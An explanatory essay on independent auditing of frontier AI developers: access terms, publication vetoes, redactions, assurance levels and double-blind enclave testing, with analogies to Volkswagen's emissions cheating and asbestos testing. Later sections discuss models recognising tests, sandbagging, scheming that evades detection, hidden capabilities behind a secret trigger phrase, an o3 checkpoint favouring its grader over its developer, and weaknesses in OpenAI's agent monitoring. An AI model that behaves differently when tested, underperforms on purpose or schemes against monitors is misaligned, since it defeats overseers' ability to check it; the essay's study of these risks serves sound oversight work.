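Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a reasonable precaution against gossip and mistakes, but it gives OpenAI some control over the testimony most likely to embarrass it. As a partial remedy, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

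Employees who are permitted to talk may still not be candid. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during work with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators. Thezvi suggests that the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage others from being open.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Any of these reasons may be genuine, but an evaluator can't easily challenge a claim about a document it hasn't seen. Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor should count a refusal of access against the company if it lacks adequate justification. An arbitrator would handle disputes, and the final report would list what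 the auditor requested but did not receive.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues relate an auditor's access to how much confidence its report deserves. In the table, "grey-box" access means a partial view of a model's inner workings, and "white-box" access means a full view.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it can reveal | What it can still miss |
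|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company; some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Deliberate concealment; undisclosed models; practices that differ from the documents |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Careless practice; selective reporting of favourable test results | Long-running concealment; problems in anything the auditor did not sample |
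| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computing; short-notice inspections; several independently chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

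At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for how it operates. They might conclude that three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun some of the company's internal tests and check that the model they examine is the one the company released. They still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

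Levels 1 and 2 can therefore catch mistakes, but they are much less likely to catch fraud, which levels 3 and 4 are meant to detect. When the stakes are very high, even a level 3 audit is not enough for readers who believe that a company would exploit any chance to cheat. Level 4 is for those readers, and Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

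They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best available at the time. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

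They roughly estimate that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if companies took this advice. But these costs are small compared with Anthropic's planned investment in its work with Accenture.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like level 1. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 share some features of level 2, such as access to training data and monitoring records, but each covers a narrow part of the company's work. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has some of the access that level 3 requires, but not the authority to examine whatever it chooses. A company with something to hide would presumably hide it where the auditor has the least access, so the weakest term in a contract is the safest guide to how much confidence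 the audit deserves.

### Who approves the text

Under contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator may publish its research if the work is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model OpenAI has not released by the planned date of publication, and anything the evaluator created using that model. Under another excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not cover research results from models the public can already use.

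Secrecy therefore lasts longest for models that the company never releases. If an evaluator found a model so dangerous that OpenAI restricted it to its own staff, terms like these would let OpenAI keep the finding from the public too. According to thezvi, Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

A right of approval lets a company object to much more than factual errors. OpenAI says its review catches such errors and protects confidential information, and it does know its own systems, so its corrections can make a report more accurate.

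OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported an informal understanding that the review was only about confidentiality, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But METR also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator writes knowing that the company must approve the text. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* had earlier described METR's work with companies as informal pilots, without formal arrangements or access commitments.

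Many readers see only the company's summary of an evaluation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". That leaves OpenAI to judge which findings are relevant.

METR got better terms for the *Frontier Risk Report* because the four companies had no right to approve the public version. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and, as a courtesy, sent the companies a draft a week before publication. In response to their comments, it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

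The companies still had a good deal of influence. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved its information for release, so readers of a report on four companies could not tell whether a fifth had dropped out. A company that disliked a passage could also threaten to leave. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which is ordinary caution, but it also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Such comparisons might have been the most useful part of the report for a regulator or a customer.

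In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR got deeper access but could publish less. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring misbehaviour by its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building.

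The evaluators found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched them, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, reports that the evaluators had not intended the pilot to provide full public transparency.

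Private reporting makes sense for this kind of test. A detailed public account could help someone exploit a flaw before the company fixes it, and a company may open its systems more readily if the results stay private. But it gives the public little basis for judging how serious the faults were or whether the repairs worked. The evaluators tested the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

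### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" within days. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

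Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood had not been free to disclose this in the summer pilot.

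The companies were worried about trade secrets. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models, then take a job with a competitor or start work on a competitor's models. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

One proposal in the talks was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, but staff are less likely to speak candidly in front of a colleague who is there to observe. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. With only a few dozen organisations in the field, such exclusive contracts could leave some developers without a competent evaluator.

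Separating teams inside the evaluator would probably do less harm. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's staff. Clubic reports that the METR team at Anthropic cannot share its work even with colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Brundage and colleagues note that companies do something similar in takeovers, when a "clean team" examines the other firm's secrets but stays out of decisions in which it could misuse them.

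Evaluators face a difficulty when a trade secret is also evidence about risk. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. METR's November 2026 report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic is an example. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what was speeding up the research were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, worsening the risks that concerned METR.

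A company has good reason to keep the details of how it sped up its research from competitors, who could use them to do the same. But an outside expert would need those details to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

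### What the companies agreed to

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR, the only evaluator in the third tier, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

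Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture among the categories. Agreeing the categories beforehand makes it harder for Anthropic to call a passage confidential merely because it is embarrassing. METR's right to object in public also gives Anthropic a reason to make few redactions.

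SecureBio, a first-tier evaluator, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. Some caution is understandable with an evaluator that has little experience of the company. But a new evaluator has to win Anthropic's trust with reports that Anthropic can block, so it has a strong reason to make the early ones agreeable. Anthropic could reduce this problem by setting in advance what an evaluator must do to move up a tier, such as completing two projects without a leak.

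The terms of OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo are closer to METR's terms at Anthropic than to those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

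### What a redaction summary statement can show

An evaluator that has seen the full evidence can publish a redaction summary statement, which tells readers whether the company removed anything important to the evaluator's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* states near the top that, except where the text notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If a company insisted on removing a crucial fact, METR would have to qualify the statement, which would draw attention to the gap.

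An evaluator can also check whether a company has been open about its redactions. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found that the public version marked the redactions accurately and that Anthropic's published reasons justified them on balance. Outsiders could not have established this from the public version alone.

The statement depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement. METR conceded that deciding what was important was subjective, and that it had left the statement unqualified even though the companies had removed several interesting details. It also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. A detail that made no difference to METR's conclusions might still matter to a reader with a different question, such as a regulator comparing how well companies monitor their AI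 agents.

A statement about redactions also cannot cover evidence that the evaluator never saw. If the spice importer showed the laboratory only five clean batches out of four hundred and removed nothing from its report, the laboratory could truthfully declare that there were no important redactions. Even evidence that the evaluator did see may leave no visible gap, because nobody has to redact material that was never in the public document. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used non-public material that Anthropic had supplied for the review, along with some from an earlier one.

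Readers therefore need to know both what access the evaluator had and what the company removed. METR proposed in October 2026 that evaluators should be open about both, and Apollo's reports on OpenAI will list the questions Apollo could not assess. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disagreements over redactions to an arbitrator. This would help an evaluator like METR, which now has to decide whether an objection is worth the risk of offending a company whose cooperation it will need again.

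## Whether the thing tested is the thing people use

An evaluator with wide access and the right to publish can still report accurately on the wrong thing. Even if the laboratory measured the paprika's 8 mg/kg correctly, the figure could mislead a supermarket buyer in three ways:

- The sample may be unrepresentative, like the importer's five clean batches out of four hundred.
- Somebody may have swapped or prepared the sample. The importer could send in a specially cleaned jar, much as the French company PIP hid unapproved silicone from the inspectors of its breast implants.
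- The product may behave differently during a test. Paprika can't do this, but a product that contains software can.

Food inspectors can avoid an unrepresentative sample by picking jars at random themselves. They keep a chain of custody to prevent swapping. This is a record showing that the sample tested is the one taken and that nobody altered it on the way. The inspector seals and labels the jar, and everyone who handles it signs for it. In some systems the inspector also divides the sample into three sealed parts, so that another laboratory can repeat the test. These steps don't help when a product behaves differently under test, because the sample is genuine.

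### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the official American emissions test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to find out what European diesel cars emitted on American roads. The award was about $69,000, according to the university's slides (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

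For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. They had first checked each car for engine faults and found none.

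Vehicle A emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and Vehicle B 5 to 20 times. Both cars passed easily on the rollers at a Californian state laboratory, with A at about half the limit and B lower still. The road tests began with warm engines, which usually pollute less than cold ones, so in that respect road emissions should have been lower. Vehicle C stayed within the limit except on the mountain road, where it exceeded it about tenfold. Ordinary driving therefore need not produce such large excesses, but the measurements could not show why A and B exceeded the limit by so much. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars, which they did not name. The university later identified A and B as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

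Volkswagen first told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions explained the readings, according to a later notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The company recalled cars for a repair in December 2014, but further tests by the California Air Resources Board (CARB) showed little improvement. The two regulators then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In September 2015, the company admitted that its software recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* put emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the limit and the number of cars at roughly 482,000.

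The ICCT did not need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, because anyone can obtain one. But the researchers could show only that laboratory and road results differed, and only a regulator that could block sales was able to get the explanation. A week after accusing Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, the EPA told all carmakers that it was adding checks to detect such software, according to Green Living Guy's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

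### Which model the evaluator tested

An AI developer can choose a flattering sample without tampering with anything. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, then published the top scorer. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* identifies the developer as Meta. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would still be about two standard deviations above the average.

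Developers also save many checkpoints of the same model, each a copy from one moment in its training, and these can behave very differently. MINT Research describes an experiment by Apollo on checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early checkpoint sided with the system that grades its answers over its developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87% of the time. An evaluator who tests a near-final checkpoint before a launch could get a result that no longer holds after a little more training.

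The evaluator also needs to know whether the company had switched the safeguards off. If a model without safeguards cannot help to build a weapon, the public version presumably can't either, so developers test versions they never intend to release. If the model without safeguards can help, the evaluator must still find out whether the safeguards would stop an ordinary user from getting that help. The EU's code of practice expects evaluators to get models with minimal safeguards, but their access varies in practice, according to *Model access for third parties*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. METR had such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Apollo could use Anthropic's Fable only with strict filters on AI research. If Fable had done badly at AI research, Apollo could not easily have told whether the model lacked the skill or the filters had blocked it.

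People increasingly use models inside larger systems, with tools and other AI agents. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation to the result. A test also covers only a sample of the questions people might ask. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, warns that its prompts are not real users' requests and that experts wrote them to be clear-cut. It also says that a good score means only that the test found no critical weakness.

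A chain of custody for an AI model would record the checkpoint, the safeguards, the standing instructions, the settings, the tools and the dates. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes part of this: evaluators should at least publish the model's specifications. The most precise label for a checkpoint is a hash, a short string computed from the model's file that changes if anything in the file changes. But an evaluator who works through an API doesn't have the file, so they can't compute the hash and must rely on the company to say which model is answering.

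### Comparing two services by their answers

An outsider can still detect many changes to a model by comparing its answers. A model chooses its words partly at random, so one answer is weak evidence, but many answers together show a recognisable pattern. For example, an evaluator might ask the audited model 100 times to pick a whole number from 1 to 10, and it picks 7 60% of the time. A month later, the evaluator asks the public service the same question 100 times, and it picks 7 only 42% of the time.

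To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the evaluator pools all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and compares the number of 7s in each. It repeats this thousands of times. If both services run the same model in the same way, the real gap should be similar to the random ones. Fewer than 2 in 100 random splits produce a gap at least as large as the real one of 18, so the two services probably differ.

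A proper test would use many prompts and combine the results into a single measure chosen in advance. An evaluator who ran the calculation on each of 100 prompts would expect one or two gaps this unlikely even if nothing had changed.

If the public service answers differently from the audited model, the difference alone does not show why. The company may have replaced the model, compressed it to save computing, or only edited its standing instructions. An evaluator that audits a model without safeguards should also record its answers with them on. Otherwise, the comparison with the public service will mostly show the effect of the safeguards.

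A match is weaker evidence than a difference, because two models may answer these prompts alike and others differently. Small changes may also take thousands of answers to detect. A company that recognised the prompts could send them to the old model and everyone else's to the new one. Evaluators could make this harder by sending ordinary-looking requests from ordinary accounts. Once they have the reference answers, they could repeat the comparison every week, which would help determine when a certificate of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose should lapse.

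### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

A developer can accidentally train a model on the questions used to test it. Questions sent through an API reach the developer's computers, and some may end up in the training data for its next model. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Evaluators have usually relied on the developer's promise not to keep the questions. They could avoid the problem by running the model themselves, but that requires its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outsider its model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

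In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners tried to protect both sides' secrets in a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a fast and inexpensive commercial model. Google withheld the weights and the code that runs the model, while AVERI, the institute that works on audit standards, kept the prompts and the model's answers from Google. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed before, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

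Both sides sent their material to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. The chip creates a new encryption key whenever the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Not even the computer's owner should be able to read what is inside.

To know what the software in the enclave would do with its prompts, AVERI would need attestation as well as encryption. Attestation provides a signed report of exactly which software is running. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes that layer's hash. The chip signs the hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. Each party supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. Each party then compares the hashes in the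 report with those of the software it has agreed to trust.

Each side also had code that it did not want the other to read, and Google's code could in principle have copied the prompts out of the enclave. Under the design, a party may black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. A program checks the hidden parts against the list. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

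1. The developer gathers the weights and code, the evaluator gathers its questions and grading code, and they agree to go ahead.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party requests the attestation report and checks it.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
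5. Each uploads its real material and code, with any redactions.
6. Each reviews the other's visible code and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose.

AVERI alone decrypted the prompts and answers from its run, and its staff graded them.

The pilot fell short of this design and relied on Google in several ways. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from open-source components was too big a job, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check it against the agreed list. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. An enclave is meant to be secure unless the computer's owner colludes with the chip's maker, but here the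 computer's owner was Google, the organisation being audited.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical details support the slightly weaker claim that Google probably could not have seen the prompts without subverting its own security services or hiding something in the code that AVERI could not inspect. That makes an accidental leak very unlikely, but a reader who suspects deliberate cheating has reason to want the evaluation run on another company's cloud, with an independent verifier.

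None of the seven steps establishes that the model in the enclave was the one Google serves to customers. AVERI could have checked this by sending both models some prompts it did not mind revealing and comparing the answers statistically.

The public did not learn how Gemini performed. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The partners published only the method, and they do not explain in their accounts why they withheld a score. The technology would have allowed them to publish one, since the parties choose who receives the result. They may have regarded the run mainly as a trial of the equipment, and Google may have agreed more readily because no score would be made public. But because only AVERI and Google know the result, nobody else has gained a new reason to believe that the model is safe.

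The pilot was a clear advance as a trial of the equipment. In a 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used public material, including GPT-2, an old and freely available model, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran both projects. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle. But the pilot needed only one processor, and the largest models would need secure clusters of them.

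### Models that recognise a test

Keeping the questions secret does not prevent evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because the model has to read the questions to answer them and their style may be enough to identify a test. In March 2025 Apollo reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often knew when it was in an alignment evaluation. In Apollo's later tests for covert misbehaviour, GPT-5.6 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than GPT-5.5 did. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, suggests in *We need 3rd party training run assessments* (2026) that GPT-5.6 may recognise these tests so easily that it has no need to write the thought down. This is a conjecture, and GPT-5.6 might instead notice tests less often. But an evaluator who only counted the mentions could record an improvement when the model had become better at recognising tests.

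Evaluation awareness mainly weakens reassuring results, while a failed test is still strong evidence that something is wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 models would misbehave in real use, and a test catches nine out of ten of those and never fails a good model. The 80 good models pass along with 2 bad ones, so only about 2% of the models that pass are bad. If 16 of the 20 bad models recognise the test and behave well during it, all 16 pass, and about 17% of the models that pass are bad, compared with 20% of all 100.

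Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the emissions test. A model may learn in training to recognise tests and behave differently during them without anyone intending it, so an honest developer can be as mistaken as the evaluator. There may also be nobody who knows about the behaviour and can admit to it, as Volkswagen did. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper white-box access to keep their tests for loss of control effective.

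A model might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that training such models on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out their full ability, while changing the prompt did not do so reliably. The training sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so an evaluator can't treat a higher score after training as proof of sandbagging.

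### Assessing the training run

If a finished model can hide its behaviour, evaluators may have to look for evidence from before it learned to do so. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that outsiders should examine how developers train their models as well as the finished models. According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. The case for examining training depends on whether the model is easier to catch before it meets both conditions.

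Meinke estimates a chance of more than roughly 50% that scheming, if it arises, would be detectable at some point in this stage of training and much harder to detect by the end. A model that has only just discovered how to game its training has to reason in writing about how to do it. With practice it needs to write less, and training that favours short reasoning encourages this. The model may also misbehave at the wrong moment, get caught and learn to be more careful. Developers who notice alarming reasoning are also likely to train it away.

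Apollo proposes three tiers of access. In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests intermediate versions of the model and does not see the training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and send the evaluator the transcripts, which Apollo thinks companies could start doing immediately. Evaluators would learn more by querying the checkpoints directly, because they could follow up on strange answers. This would also remove some doubt about which checkpoint produced the transcripts.

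In a data inspection, the evaluator examines the examples, tasks and scoring rules used in training, and the records of the model's attempts. These can show whether training rewarded the model for deception, which a checkpoint evaluation cannot show. They could also expose deliberate concealment. Meinke imagines a developer that trains a model to hide its skill at AI research unless the user enters a secret phrase, perhaps to avoid government scrutiny. This would resemble Volkswagen's software. An evaluator with only the final model would have to guess the phrase, but it must appear somewhere in the training data. A developer that had planted it would probably not volunteer those records, so the evaluator would also need a way to check that the data were complete.

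A process review covers the developer's decisions. The developer logs each problem it noticed during training and how it responded. One fix may be reasonable, but repeatedly training a model on nicer-looking reasoning could teach it to leave signs of misbehaviour out of its written reasoning. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this training is too much.

Developers' most obvious objection is that their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Apollo distinguishes between material that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and ideas that fit into a few sentences. An evaluator can study bulk material on the developer's own computers, with limits on how much data can leave. Confidentiality agreements are the standard protection for short ideas, because the evaluator cannot forget what it has learned. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run,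 or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

A harder problem is that nobody has yet watched a real schemer emerge, so evaluators do not know exactly what to look for. They need access to develop a method, but companies have little reason to grant it before a method exists. Small pilots could help, but a clean report from an untested method would deserve little confidence.

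Alex Mallen of Redwood Research finds it somewhat more plausible that a model would reason its way into subversion while in use than that the problem would begin in training, MINT Research reports. In that case, the training records might contain no sign of it. In the post Mallen was commenting on, Meinke had argued that such a model would already need a stable goal and an accurate idea of how closely people were watching it, and doubted that it could work out either from general reasoning. The o3 experiment shows that checkpoints differ, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the unwanted behaviour was more common in the late checkpoint and Apollo's argument is about evidence that fades.

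Apollo intends to do these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. Still, Anthropic's experience suggests that developers' own checks miss things. According to MINT Research, Anthropic disclosed that its checks on the training of Claude Mythos Preview had not caught every faulty training task before the model learned from it. Outside assessors could work during training without delaying the launch, which removes one of the main practical objections to testing before release.

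## How the test method changes the result

An assessor who searches the records of a whole training run and finds no scheming may have missed some. Similarly, when a food laboratory reports a contaminant as "not detected", the result depends on the smallest amount its method can detect.

### What "not detected" means

The limit of detection is the smallest amount of a substance that a method can reliably tell from none. If the laboratory testing the importer's paprika has a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, it will report "not detected" both for paprika containing 0.4 mg/kg and for paprika containing none. A laboratory with a more sensitive instrument would detect the 0.4 mg/kg, and both laboratories' reports would be correct. "Not detected" therefore means little unless the limit is printed beside it, and a company that wants that result has a reason to prefer a less sensitive method.

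Pass-or-fail tests have a similar limit, which depends on the number of trials. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If it would comply with 1% of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean run less likely still, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about 1%. After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p that fits the result is given by

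(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes every trial in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and 3,000 with a rate of up to about 0.1%. Even 1% may be too high for a popular product, because if the public sends a million requests that the model should refuse, it could comply with 10,000 of them.

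The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluator wrote ten questions and reworded each one 30 times, the model may treat all 30 versions alike. The 300 refusals would then provide little more evidence than ten, and the failure rate could be as high as about a quarter. The trials must also be typical of real use. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) estimates that measuring what a model can do with 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, and warns that a narrower set could miss the kind of task the model fails. The grader must recognise failures too. If it misses half of them, 300 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%. The rule also doesn't account for a model that behaves better because it recognises the test.

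A low failure rate on ordinary requests may be a poor measure of how well a model's safeguards withstand a determined attacker. If one random request in 1,000 gets past the safeguards, an attacker who tries 1,000 unrelated wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Asbestos in Johnson's Baby Powder

Talc and asbestos can form close together in the ground, so talc mined for cosmetics may contain asbestos, which causes cancer when people inhale it. Health authorities recognise no safe level of exposure. A company that calls its talc "asbestos-free" is claiming that it contains no asbestos at all, which no test can establish.

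In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a private laboratory, AMA Analytical Services, cosmetics in jars marked only with code numbers. Jar D-58 held Johnson's Baby Powder. The laboratory's *Certificate of Analysis* (2019) describes how staff took three portions of less than a gram each, burned off the organic matter, treated the remainder with acid and examined what was left under two kinds of microscope. Using a polarised light microscope, which identifies minerals by how they bend light, the analysts found no asbestos in any portion. Using an electron microscope, which can show much smaller fibres, they found no asbestos fibres in the first portion, two in the second and four in the third. All six were chrysotile, a common type of asbestos.

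An electron microscope covers a tiny area, so a count of six fibres can represent a far larger number per gram. AMA's limit of detection was a single short fibre, and its formula implies that the analysts effectively examined only about a ten-millionth of a gram of each portion. One fibre in that amount corresponds to roughly ten million per gram. By the rule of three, even the first portion, where they found none, could have contained some 30 million fibres per gram. By weight, the highest result was only 0.00002%. The company accurately quoted that percentage, and testing experts were also accurate in telling Reuters that the finding could mean millions of fibres per gram.

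The count also depended on the rule for counting clusters. AMA first based its figure for the third portion on two structures, one of which was a cluster. It later counted the cluster as three fibres, which raised the total to four. AMA considered four the minimum for measuring the amount of asbestos rather than only detecting it.

Johnson & Johnson recalled about 33,000 bottles in October 2019 and hired two other laboratories. These laboratories ran 155 tests and reported no asbestos, according to Johnson & Johnson's *Company Investigation Confirms No Asbestos in Johnson's Baby Powder* (2019). The company concluded that the most likely explanation was contamination of the sample, an analyst's error at AMA, or both. It also said that AMA had departed from standard practice and had not fully confirmed that the fibres were asbestos. AMA's records give some support to this last point, because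 they show that an analyst identified one of the six fibres by its tubular shape.

The 155 tests are weaker evidence than their number implies. Only 32 used powder from the same bottle, and the rest used other powder from the recalled lot or from six neighbouring lots. The tests also used four different methods. At least two of them, polarised light and X-ray diffraction (which identifies minerals from the way they scatter X-rays), are poor at finding so little asbestos. AMA itself had found nothing under polarised light in the two portions where the electron microscope showed fibres. Negative results from these less sensitive methods therefore do not contradict a positive result from the electron microscope.

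FDA officials stood by AMA's result. They said the conflicting results did not surprise them, because contaminants are not evenly spread through talc and different methods can give different results (Reuters, in Carrier Management, 2019). They also noted that there was no standard test for asbestos in talc (Insurance Journal, 2019). The company replied that milling and mixing make its powder uniform.

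Luck could explain why AMA's three portions differed. If the powder was evenly mixed and each portion contained two fibres on average, about one portion in seven would show none. But the chance of finding none in ten such portions is about two in a billion. So if the company's laboratories ran even ten tests on that bottle with AMA's sensitivity, luck cannot explain the conflict. Either the fibres were bunched together in the bottle, as the FDA's explanation requires, or they got into the sample somewhere else.

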